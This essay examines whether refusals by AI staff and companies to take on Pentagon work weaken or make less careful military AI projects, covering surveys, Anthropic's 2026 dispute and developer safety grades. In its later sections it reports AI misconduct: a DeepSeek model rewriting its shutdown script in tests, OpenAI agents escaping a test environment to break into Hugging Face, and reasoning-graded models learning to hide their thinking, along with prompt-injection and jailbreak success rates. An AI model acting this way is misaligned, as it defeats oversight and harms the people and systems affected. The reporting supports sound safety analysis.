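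The Pentagon also loses people who have no moral objection to working for it. Respondents often complained about paperwork, security clearances and limits on publishing. Those who were positive about the work were more likely than the critics to complain about clearances and poorly resourced projects. Nearly a fifth of the respondents who gave their citizenship were not American, which normally rules out a clearance. RAND's *Comparing the Organizational Cultures of the Department of Defense and Silicon Valley* notes that people also blame cultural differences for the Pentagon's difficulty recruiting top AI talent. An official who blames ethical objections for a weak team may be seeing the effects of bureaucracy.

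Military work carries more prestige in some countries than in others. Israel drafts most of its young people, and Unit 8200, the army's signals-intelligence unit, takes some of the most talented. Serving there helps people get technology jobs later, so an Israeli military project can recruit from the country's best talent early. Researchers' attitudes also vary with where they studied. Zhang and colleagues found that, on a scale from −2 (strongly oppose) to 2 (strongly support), those with a first degree from China rated work on autonomous weapons −0.89 on average, compared with −1.24 for those with a first degree from the United States and −1.46 for those with one from Europe. The Chinese-educated group slightly favoured work on surveillance for intelligence agencies, which the other two groups opposed. That group had only about 40 people, and few of the survey's respondents worked in China,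 so most of the group were probably judging work for a government other than China's.

### More skilled, or only more scrupulous?

A project could lose many objectors without losing its best people if the objectors were no more skilled than anyone else. Few studies have measured both skill and scruples in the same people. The best evidence comes from India. In *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service* (2014), Hanna and Wang tested 669 final-year students. Each student rolled a die 42 times in private and earned more for reporting higher numbers. Nobody could prove that any one student had lied, but 34 per cent reported totals that an honest person would reach less than 1 per cent of the time.

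Students who cheated were 6.3 per cent more likely to want a government job. Cheating predicted this preference about as well among the most able students as among the rest, so choosing the most able applicants would not change how honest the civil service is. Hanna and Wang had reason to expect a stronger link among the most able. Private employers in India pay more for ability, while government pay depends mostly on length of service. An able person who still chooses the government must want something besides the salary, which could be the satisfaction of public service or the chance to take bribes. The entrance exams would weaken the expected link, since able people pass them more easily.

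The dice game also predicted how people behaved in a real job. Hanna and Wang gave it to 165 government nurses from an earlier experiment, in which Hanna and another researcher had checked attendance at random over two years. Nurses with above-average dice scores were 7.1 per cent more likely to be fraudulently absent. This bears on the prediction that projects become more careless, because it suggests that the people a dishonest workplace attracts neglect their duties more. Whether government work attracts dishonest people depends on the country. In Denmark, which has little corruption, Barfort and colleagues (2019) found in *Sustaining Honesty in Public Service* that it attracted honest people instead.

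If skill is unrelated to ethical objections in AI too, the loss of skill depends on how many people a project needs. Imagine 1,000 qualified people ranked by skill, of whom 55 per cent refuse, the share of Zhang's respondents who would avoid a project on autonomous weapons. A project that needs 20 people would lose about 11 of the best 20, but could replace them without going much below the 44th person on the list. One that needs 400 would have to go down to about the 889th. The small team would lose little skill on average, unless one of the 11 knew something that nobody else did. Both projects, however, would lose everyone who refused, so the loss of conscience does not depend on size in the same way.

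The most skilled people may refuse work more often even if they are no more scrupulous than others, because someone with several job offers can turn one down and still have work, while a graduate with no other offers may take a job they think is wrong. But the most skilled also get the largest offers from the employers they disapprove of. Among the 2026 students, 83 per cent of those at Waterloo and Toronto, where big technology companies recruit actively, had applied to at least one of these companies, compared with 40 per cent at Queen's University. This is a small hint that opportunity does not lead to restraint, but the applications were to companies such as Google's parent Alphabet and Amazon, so they are weak evidence about weapons work.

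The surveys of professionals don't settle whether ethical objections keep the most skilled people out. Zhang and colleagues' respondents were skilled by any ordinary standard, since they had published at conferences that reject most submissions, and they strongly opposed autonomous weapons. But the researchers who did not reply were more eminent. Their average h-index, which measures how much a person has published and how often others cite it, was about 20, compared with 14 for those who did. Some of that gap reflects age, since a third of the respondents were still doing their doctorates. Zhang and colleagues compared attitudes by place of education and type of employer, but not by accomplishment.

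The evidence is therefore stronger that objectionable work loses scrupulous people than that it loses the most skilled ones. Even the first claim needs care when applied to AI, because the experiments used jobs that almost everyone thought were wrong. Only 11.6 per cent of participants in the gun-lobby study considered it ethical to move money to the National Rifle Association. People disagree much more about defence work. When Aiken and colleagues asked for the most convincing reason to take on a Pentagon AI project, about 65 per cent of respondents named some way of doing good, most often for their country. A project that loses engineers who think military AI is wrong may keep others who think it is their duty, and there is no obvious reason they would be less willing to report a failed test. The more worrying recruits are those who share the objection but join anyway for the money. One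 of the 2026 students described an application as "contingent on how much they are willing to buy my morals from me".

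## What happened when AI staff and companies refused the Pentagon's terms?

Survey answers are only weak evidence of what happens when people turn down a real project. Employees or whole companies have refused work on the Pentagon's AI contracts several times since 2018, and outsiders can usually find out who did the work instead.

### Project Maven after Google

Google gave in to its employees in 2018 but kept working on Project Maven until its contract ran out the following March. Palantir, a data-analysis company that already worked for the US military and intelligence agencies, took over much of the work. The project began with analysis of drone footage and has since grown into the Maven Smart System, which combines images and reports from many sources and helps officers choose targets. US Central Command used Maven software to help find targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria in February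 2024, and three months later the Army awarded Palantir a contract for the system worth up to $480 million.

So the project became roughly what the protesters had feared. The protests may have slowed it down, since Google had far more AI researchers than Palantir in 2018, but nobody can say by how much.

The protest had a larger effect on Google. The company published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons, and dropped its bid for a $10 billion Pentagon contract. It kept the ban on weapons until February 2025. Some Pentagon officials still hesitated to rely on Google in March 2026 because it had withdrawn once before, according to a New York Times report quoted by Turner, the safety researcher who later resigned from Google DeepMind.

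### Anthropic's refusal

The next big refusal came from a company's leaders. In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI, each worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's Claude was already the most deeply embedded of the companies' models. Palantir had built it into the Maven Smart System to sort and analyse intelligence.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what happened next, mostly from undisputed facts. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and let the military use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered that every Pentagon AI contract include similar "any lawful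 use" wording.

Anthropic's objections were both technical and moral. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that when used for surveillance it might collect more about Americans than its user intended. He wrote that the limits came from "our understanding of how these particular models behave". He also said that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted.

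At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them. Anthropic had until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree to the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, Hegseth would either label it a supply-chain risk or use emergency powers to make it supply Claude without the limits. Congress created the supply-chain risk category to keep saboteurs out of military systems. Anthropic refused. On the 27th, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out, and Hegseth announced that Anthropic would be designated a supply-chain risk.

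The Pentagon mainly argued that an elected government, bound by law, should decide how its armed forces use what they buy. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but the two sides disagreed about what that meant in practice. According to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, Anthropic's leaders said in December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the limits. An officer under attack can hardly wait for a supplier to answer. Michael also warned that a hostile company could hide flaws in a model that the Pentagon cannot fully inspect, or disable the model during an operation.

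The judge found no evidence for the second half of that warning. Once Anthropic has delivered a model, it cannot change it, shut it down or see what the military asks it. The first half is more plausible, because Anthropic trains each new version, and the Pentagon would have to trust the company or catch any hidden fault in tests. But the government's lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other "black box" model, so the argument depended on whether the Pentagon trusted Anthropic.

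Michael also made an argument that does not depend on the quarrel. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), he called it a mistake to have relied on a single model, since its maker might fall behind competitors. This is a good reason to add suppliers but a weaker reason to expel one, since expelling one leaves the Pentagon with fewer to choose from.

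The Pentagon had used two different laws against Anthropic, so the case went to two courts, which disagreed. On 27 August the California judge ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. The judge noted that, the day after Hegseth formally made the designation, Michael had emailed Amodei to say "we are very close here" on a contract. The judge also accepted that the Pentagon is free to buy its AI from whomever it likes. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion under the other law by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as holding that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic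 PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought in November that the court would probably agree to do so.

### Who took over the work

OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal within hours of Anthropic's deadline and claimed to have secured the same protections against autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Turner notes that some analysts found wide loopholes in the wording. Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" in a leaked memo to staff, but he was describing a competitor that had just won Anthropic's former customer.

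Google followed in late April with a classified deal for "any lawful government purpose". Its contract includes a statement that Google's AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But Google has no right to veto the government's lawful decisions, and it must help adjust its safety filters when the government asks.

On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX, which by then owned the maker of Grok. Michael presented them as proof that the biggest technology companies supported the armed forces "for all lawful use cases".

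Moving the Pentagon's classified work off Claude took most of the year. In June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved, and that the Maven work had moved months earlier. On 5 October the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products, according to 정's *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (2026).

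Unclassified work followed a similar course. The Pentagon had planned to offer Claude on GenAI.mil, its chatbot service for staff, but the dispute ended that plan. Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that Grok and ChatGPT joined the service on 31 August. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions* that the service already had 1.7 million users out of a workforce of about 3 million.

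On 11 February, while negotiating its classified deal, Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones, even though its entry had advanced. Google officially cited a lack of "resourcing", but Bloomberg News, which Turner quotes, saw records showing that the decision followed an internal ethics review.

That review could work because Google knew what the drones were for. Turner points out that Google gets no such advance notice under the classified deal, since the military does not have to report each use. Ethics reviewers have little to examine when a company sells a general-purpose model for any lawful purpose. An engineer who would have refused to build the drone swarm may never learn that Gemini is being used to help run one.

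### Why Google's staff could not stop the deal

The thousands of employees who protested in 2018 got their way, but those who tried in 2026 failed. Turner, who led much of the 2026 effort at DeepMind, published a long account of it in July. The account is especially useful here because Turner tried to use the scarcity of talent as leverage, and Belfield had credited that scarcity with earlier victories.

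Turner thought Google would not care if 100 ordinary research engineers quit, because AI teams depend on a few people who are very hard to replace. Turner therefore planned to persuade one of them, Jeff Dean. Dean, Google's chief scientist and co-leader of its Gemini project, had signed a public pledge in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons. Turner thought Google might decline the deal if Dean told its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that he would quit over it. Turner preferred this to organising a group of senior staff, because Google could break up a group by offering some of its members retention bonuses.

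About 250 employees signed a petition asking Dean to do everything possible to stop a deal without limits. Turner also recruited signatories for a legal brief supporting Anthropic, and Dean signed it. The New York Times reported in March that the signatures had added to officials' worries that Google might pull out again, and Turner believes they made the Pentagon more hesitant.

Turner then used vacation days to write a 25-page proposal with contract wording, a review body and a way to audit compliance. It would have allowed missile defence and logistics but barred targeting without human control over each engagement. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, told Turner to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. According to Turner, they never did. Meanwhile, managers kept assuring staff that Google would not sign an "all lawful use" deal. More than 600 employees sent Pichai a final letter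 opposing classified contracts. Turner learned from a group chat at 11:45 p.m. that the deal had gone through.

According to Turner, the people with real leverage did not use it, partly because they feared the Trump administration. Dean still works at Google, and Turner guesses from the weak contract that Dean never threatened to leave. Turner describes private conversations only sparingly and admits that readers cannot check them. Apparently nobody threatened to quit, so it is unclear whether doing so would have worked. Turner's account does suggest that scarce skills give people bargaining power only if they are prepared to give up a job they love.

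Other things had changed since 2018. The employees who opposed Maven wanted Google to leave one contract, but by 2026 military use of AI was too widespread for protesters to target a single contract. Google had already dropped its ban on weapons work, so they could no longer appeal to the company's own rules to stop the deal. The government had just shown what it was willing to do to a company that refused, and OpenAI had shown how quickly a competitor would step in. Turner concedes that xAI would have handed over its models whatever Google did, but thinks that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic together might have held out.

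Turner resigned, turned down an approach from OpenAI's safety team and was out of work when the essay appeared. Turner then knew of only one other person who had left over the deal, René Mayrhofer, a director of Android security. Andreas Kirsch, a DeepMind research scientist, had written an essay agreeing with Turner that Hassabis's influence inside Google was no substitute for binding rules, and later resigned too. Sofia Liguori stopped working the day after Google announced the deal, using sick leave and holiday. Biddle reported that she resigned in October, objecting to Google's contracts with the Israeli military as well as the Pentagon.

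None of these departures is likely to have weakened the Pentagon's project. Liguori had joined DeepMind to work on routing electricity through the grid, Mayrhofer worked on phones, and Turner was one of hundreds of research scientists. Google had already built the models it agreed to supply. Google lost some safety skill and some people willing to object, which are the losses expected under the adverse-selection argument. But a few people leaving a laboratory of that size cannot have made its staff much less scrupulous on average.

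### How much capability did the Pentagon lose?

The Pentagon's instructions of 5 March gave its offices 180 days, until 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products. About five weeks after that deadline, and seven months after the order, the BBC reported that the work was finished. According to the Korean account of the BBC's report, the delay was due to the number of systems that contained Claude.

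The switch took seven months, but that doesn't measure how far the refusal set the military back, because Claude stayed in service until its replacements were ready, and Amodei had offered to help with the handover. The Pentagon had to divert effort to moving and retesting its systems, and it may have gone without newer versions of Claude in the meantime. These setbacks are small compared with losing the ability to use AI at all.

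Officials deny that the new models are any worse. Michael told reporters that the change had "been great", that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Anthropic's model, and that they found Grok far faster than either. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said that Anthropic's AI had "already been replaced" with no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Michael wrote the memo that justified expelling Anthropic, and Palantir runs the system in question, so any other answer would have embarrassed them both. Grok's speed does not show that its answers about targets are correct. Michael's comparison of ChatGPT with Anthropic's model is also a little unfair, because a deployed model does not improve with time and users were probably comparing a new ChatGPT with an old Claude.

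Two other pieces of evidence suggest that the Pentagon valued what it was giving up. Hegseth had threatened to force Anthropic to keep supplying Claude, which would make little sense if any competitor's model would do. The National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had also begun deploying Mythos, a new Anthropic model with strong cybersecurity skills, within weeks of the ban, according to news reports cited by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. If those reports are right, the government made an exception where it could find no equal substitute.

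An official told Vincent anonymously that, with a personal Claude subscription at home, they could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government computers. The official blamed the government's systems, where staff could not build AI agents or connect the chatbot to their email, so putting Claude on those systems might not have helped much. For everyday office work, at least, the choice of model seems to matter less than what the Pentagon lets its staff do with it.

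The loss of capability was therefore probably small, although no public data compare Claude's performance on military tasks with that of the models that replaced it. A small loss is to be expected when several companies sell similar products, because a project that loses its best supplier switches to the second best, which in AI may be only months behind.

If a project loses only a little capability, even a small loss of care can outweigh the reduction in danger. In the earlier invented example of a well-staffed project, a fall in the chance of success from 0.8 to 0.78 would reduce the danger slightly, but a rise in the chance of an accident after success from 10 to about 10.8 per cent would cancel that benefit. Any larger rise would make the project more dangerous than before.

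### Did the work become less careful?

The obvious comparison is between Anthropic's contract, which had firm limits, and the later ones, which have weaker limits or none. But Anthropic's refusal did not cause that change. Since January, Hegseth's policy had been to accept no AI contract without the "any lawful use" wording. If Anthropic had given in, the Pentagon would have used Claude on those terms. The refusal mainly decided which company's model the Pentagon would use without firm limits. (Perhaps a compromise was possible, as Michael's email in March suggests, but the two sides never signed one.)

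The old limits were also weaker in practice than they looked. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, they were purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them technologically and could not directly see how the military used Claude. The military version had a monitor that scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic could not see the scores, and the monitor could not block anything. A Pentagon official who wanted to break the rules would have had to worry about lawyers and leaks, but not about Anthropic noticing. The limits still had some effect, because most officials try to follow contracts, and a reluctant officer can cite a written ban when refusing an order.

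A model can also be careful by declining some requests. In *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, Biddle (2026) reported that a contract document released under a freedom-of-information lawsuit includes a request for OpenAI to provide a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says that the document was an early draft and that it rejected the phrase. Both OpenAI and the Pentagon say the signed contract does not contain it.

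There are reasons to doubt the denials. The request asked only for final contracts, and none of the released documents is marked as a draft. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then told The Intercept a few hours later to disregard that. Outsiders cannot settle the matter without the signed contract. But OpenAI itself says the Pentagon proposed the phrase, so there is little doubt that the Pentagon wanted it.

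An agency can want fewer refusals from an AI model without being reckless. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, America's public health agency, found that the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of the agency's prompts, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. Soldiers also have legitimate reasons to ask about explosives and poisons. But training a model to refuse less may remove refusals that would have stopped a mistake or a crime, along with the silly ones. How much care the military loses depends on which refusals are removed, and neither OpenAI nor the Pentagon has published that.

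Someone also has to watch for the model itself going wrong. One of the best methods, which Turner describes, is for trained people to read a model's chain of thought, the working it writes out before it answers. Google's staff cannot do this because classified computers are cut off from the companies that built the models. Turner, a specialist but an outsider, expects that by default the military will have nobody trained to do it either. The same gap existed when the military used Claude, because Anthropic could not see the prompts, but changing supplier removed a company that had been telling the Pentagon where its model was likely to fail.

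Testing before use is also mostly the customer's job. The Pentagon and the cloud companies tested each new Claude model before it went into service, and Anthropic neither ran nor supervised those tests. If the same people test the replacements to the same standard, some of the earlier care will remain, though the Pentagon has cut its testing staff. The replacement companies' safety records also matter, because their engineers decide how a model behaves before it reaches the testers.

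No public accident record compares the old systems with the new ones, and because of secrecy, outsiders are unlikely to get one soon. Even the supplier may not find out when something goes wrong. Turner notes that Amodei still does not know what part, if any, Claude played in the bombing of a girls' school in Iran. The bombing happened under the contract with the stricter limits. The absence of reported accidents since the switch is therefore very weak evidence that the replacements are safe.

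The treatment of Anthropic may also have made the remaining suppliers less willing to speak up. The California judge concluded that the government wanted to make a public example of the company. In October Vincent reported that 17 former officials from both parties had warned that the appeals court's ruling would "threaten all defense contractors". Suppliers that saw a competitor lose government business for describing its model's limits have a reason to keep quiet about the limits of their own models. This would be adverse selection among companies, and it would make the work less careful even if no engineers left.

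There is little evidence that this has happened. Google withdrew from the drone contest before the designation. OpenAI had agreed to its expanded contract on 6 February, so if it did reject the refusal wording, it probably did so before the designation too. Neither case shows how a supplier behaves after seeing what happened to Anthropic. Microsoft's conduct is a better test. It filed a court brief supporting Anthropic in March, and in May it was still among the eight companies with new Pentagon agreements.

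## Are AI developers with less talent also less careful?

A contract shows only part of how careful an AI supplier is, because most of the work of making a model safe happens before any customer sees it. Outsiders have begun to grade that work. If a shortage of talent makes projects careless, the developers with the least talented staff should get the worst grades.

### How outsiders measure care

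The broadest comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published twice a year by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks. For the July edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using evidence on 37 indicators, such as whether a company tests its models for dangerous abilities and whether it protects whistleblowers. Each expert graded only the areas they knew and decided how much to weight each indicator. The institute converted the letter grades to numbers (an A is 4, an F is 0), averaged the experts' grades within each area, and then averaged the areas.

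In the table, "safety frameworks" means a company's published plans for handling severe risks. "Current harms" mostly covers how the company's released models behave on safety benchmarks and in known incidents.

| Developer | Overall score | Safety frameworks | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B− | B− |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | C− | D− |
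| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | C− |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | C− |
| xAI | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D− |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F |

The three companies at the top of the table also make the most capable models and can hire almost anyone, which seems to support the careless-project prediction. But the experts relied mainly on what companies publish, so a company that tests carefully but doesn't publish its results gets a low grade. One indicator records whether a company answered the institute's survey. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

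Experts told DIGITIMES that Chinese firms are discreet about AI dangers because the authorities are wary of them, whereas American firms publish risk reports partly to help raise money. The outlet also relayed a report that DeepSeek had completed an evaluation of its systems' most serious risks but had not published it. Z.ai and Alibaba get better grades than both Meta and xAI for current harms, where the grades depend less on what a company chooses to disclose.

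Government testers can avoid the disclosure problem by examining the models directly. In 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American government's AI testing body, evaluated three DeepSeek models. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, agents built on the most secure of the three were 12 times more likely than leading American ones to follow malicious instructions that an attacker had inserted into their tasks. When testers used a common method of bypassing safeguards, the same model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

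The government was hardly a neutral judge, since Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented the results as proof that "American AI dominates". But CAISI's later *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that none of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked on the Chinese developer's model, and that it refused most openly malicious hacking requests. Its safeguards had large gaps elsewhere. It never refused to build working attacks on software when testers didn't state a malicious purpose, and it answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did.

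All these Chinese models have open weights, so anyone can download and run them. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, without any filters that Z.ai adds to its online service, but tested the American models with their makers' filters switched on. The comparison fairly shows what someone who downloads GLM-5.2 could do with it, but it is a poor measure of the skill of Z.ai's engineers. Such filters can change a model's behaviour a lot. Concordia AI, an outside evaluator, found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40 per cent of tests without filters and 12 per cent with them, according to *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

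Whitehead (2026) reported in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* that open-weight models also did worst in a new comparison of how models behave as agents. Part of what looks like carelessness in Chinese developers therefore comes from managers' decisions about how to release models, which better engineers could only partly make up for.

### Do the low-graded companies have weaker staff?

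DeepSeek has the best-studied workforce of the three companies that failed. In June 2026 the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, published an analysis by Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart of the 356 researchers who wrote DeepSeek's seven main papers. The median researcher had 681 citations, up from 249 among the smaller group of a year earlier. The 31 people who had worked on all seven papers had a median of about 1,200. These figures suggest that DeepSeek does not have to settle for researchers other companies didn't hire. Johnston and Zegart's earlier paper, *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, had already rejected the popular belief that inexperienced staff built DeepSeek's first successes.

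Some of the increase reflects how quickly other researchers cited DeepSeek's 2025 papers. Still, the company's safety grade fell from D to F between the winter and summer editions of the index, as its researchers became more eminent and its core team remained stable.

Citations are a better guide to technical skill than to safety skill. A researcher can have thousands of citations for making models cheaper to train and know nothing about testing whether a model will deceive its users. Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute that its safety centre had "10+" technical staff, who work on the immediate safety of its products. OpenAI listed eight lines of safety research, including work on dangerous capabilities and on models that scheme against their users. So the low-graded companies may well have plenty of technical skill but too little safety skill, though nobody has consistently counted safety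 specialists across the industry.

A company's models are an even less reliable guide to how talented its staff are. CAISI estimated in May 2026 that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reported that much of Chinese developers' apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models. The committee has political reasons to play down Chinese skill. But if the committee is right, a company that can't hire the best people can still get some of the results of their work, and keeping talent away from it would weaken it less than one would expect from its staff list.

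The other two failing companies also started with strong researchers. Former DeepMind and Meta scientists founded Mistral, and xAI's founding team came largely from Google, DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft. Meta is the best evidence for a link between talent and care. It spent much of 2025 recruiting leading researchers from competitors with enormous pay offers, and then rose from sixth to fourth in the index. Its new laboratory has a team for preparedness, red-teaming (attacking its own models to find faults) and alignment. But Meta was also facing American and European compliance deadlines by then, so the new recruits may have contributed little to the improvement.

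### Money, rules and priorities

Lack of money explains some of the low grades, since thorough testing is expensive and Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was only $105 million. But it cannot explain why Meta, one of the richest companies in the world, scored half as much as Anthropic. Several of the missing precautions are also cheap, such as publishing a whistleblowing policy, which only Anthropic and OpenAI had done.

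National rules have a visible effect, but it does not always favour the companies with high grades. The institute's experts thought the grades of Z.ai and Alibaba largely reflected Chinese regulation rather than the companies' own initiative. In the institute's survey, Z.ai reported a policy of promptly telling a regulator if testing shows that a model is too risky to release, while OpenAI reported no written policy requiring it to tell anyone outside the company. The European Union has some of the strictest AI laws, but its leading developer came last. If Google DeepMind counts as American, American companies scored about one point higher on average than Chinese ones, while Anthropic and xAI, both American, were two points apart.

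Z.ai and DeepSeek are the most useful pair to compare because they are subject to the same national rules, and GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored within a few points of each other on most of the software, science and mathematics tests that CAISI gave both. Yet GLM-5.2 seemed more resistant to hijacking and jailbreaks than the other Chinese open-weight models CAISI tested, and Z.ai scored nearly twice as high as DeepSeek in the index. Neither rules nor technical skill can explain much of that difference. It more likely comes from what each company's managers wanted, and perhaps also from the few safety specialists they chose to hire.

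Managers can change their priorities. In August, Z.ai held back the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks because it was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). On 3 December, DeepSeek published its first policy on severe risks, five months after the institute had given it a failing grade, partly for not having one. DeepSeek promises to test models without their online filters before releasing any weights. It will compare each model with the strongest open and closed competitors in four areas of risk, and an ethics committee of at least seven people must approve the release of the more dangerous models' weights. Safety evaluators must be independent of release managers.

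The policy leaves DeepSeek a lot of freedom. It relies on expert judgement without fixed numerical limits, and DeepSeek has not promised to publish its full analysis of the most capable models. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, added that nobody yet knows whether companies will keep such promises when they conflict with profit. But DeepSeek could not have written such a plan without people who understood the risks, so a lack of knowledge was probably not the main reason it had no plan in July.

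### State-backed laboratories

The institute grades only companies, so there are no comparable scores for government-funded laboratories. In China, the two kinds of organisation overlap. Researchers from Tsinghua, a public university, founded Z.ai. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt and Nong, 2025) concluded that government support had played a substantial role in the growth of Chinese open-weight models.

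At least one state-backed institute has helped private companies be more careful. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI jointly wrote a framework for managing the risks of the most advanced AI, and DeepSeek's new policy refers to its red lines. Yi Zeng, who founded the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, was one of the seven experts behind the index. An institute that doesn't have to sell a product is freer to publish work that would slow one down, so public laboratories are poor evidence of what the same researchers would do at a company under commercial pressure or on a secret military project.

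It is less clear whether state money, prestige or a sense of duty helps such laboratories recruit people who would otherwise have scruples. The closest evidence is about DeepSeek, a private company. Of the 271 DeepSeek researchers whose careers the Hoover Institution could trace, 145 had worked only at Chinese institutions. Among those who had moved between countries, 70 per cent ended up in China. Patriotism might explain that, but so might family, pay or the difficulty of getting an American visa. State employers may also be recruiting from people with fewer scruples, since Chinese-educated researchers in the 2019 survey objected less to military and intelligence work.

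People with strong scruples do join public bodies whose purpose they share. David Krueger, who initiated a well-known 2023 statement that AI could cause human extinction, became a founding research director of the British government's AI Security Institute. He would be unlikely to join a government laboratory racing to build the strongest model.

### What changed when safety staff left?

Comparing companies cannot show whether losing careful people makes a given company worse. OpenAI is closer to a test case, because nearly half the staff who had worked on its long-term risks had left by August 2024. The index began after those departures, so it has no earlier grade for comparison, but some later changes are visible.

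OpenAI kept publishing safety work. It started a blog for unfinished alignment research, and in May 2026 it disclosed that it had accidentally graded some models on their written reasoning, which can teach a model to hide what it is thinking. The experts rated OpenAI highest of any company for risk assessment because it tested for a wider range of dangers and worked with more outside evaluators. But OpenAI indicated that outside testing finished only after its staff had been using the model widely for a while.

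OpenAI's safety commitments also weakened. Its safety plan now lets the company relax its requirements if competitors behave less carefully, and its leaders can overrule the internal group that advises them on safety. Competition is a better explanation for this than the departures, because companies that gained safety researchers loosened their promises too. Anthropic hired several of the people who left OpenAI, including Jan Leike, who had co-led its team for controlling very powerful AI, yet Anthropic also gave up its promise to pause on its own if its models became too dangerous. Google DeepMind and Meta made similar retreats. The 2013 race model would also predict weaker commitments when the leading companies are close together.

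A company that loosens its promises may still be careful. On 18 November OpenAI announced that it had paused some internal training to meet its safety standards, and Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, 刘 reported. Both companies were describing their own conduct, and neither would have lost much by pausing if the other was delayed too.

xAI fits the careless-project prediction better. It fell from fourth to seventh in the index between winter and summer, and the experts found no sign that it had a meaningful safety team. It failed on current harms partly because its Grok chatbot had reportedly produced sexual images of real people, including minors, on a large scale. Nothing in its safety plan requires it to hold back a model that crosses one of its own danger thresholds. Safety specialists would probably have foreseen the trouble with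 images. However, a company whose leaders don't want a safety team may also ignore the specialists it has, so the missing staff and the harm could have the same cause.

Some companies also have trouble hearing from careful employees who stay. The experts noted retaliation complaints at Google DeepMind and the alleged firing of Ryan Beiermeister at OpenAI, and judged that both companies' records on whistleblowing fell short of their policies.

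### The break-in at Hugging Face

The worst publicly known accident of 2026 happened at one of the best-staffed companies. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that in July, OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking skills escaped the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence for its index on 3 June, weeks before this happened. Its experts ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, but warned that companies were neglecting the dangers of using models internally before release, which is where OpenAI's controls failed. A company can evidently test more thoroughly than any of its competitors and still fail to contain the test.

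Talented developers do not always build good safeguards against misuse either. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that testers could bypass the safeguards of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5 for under $300 each.

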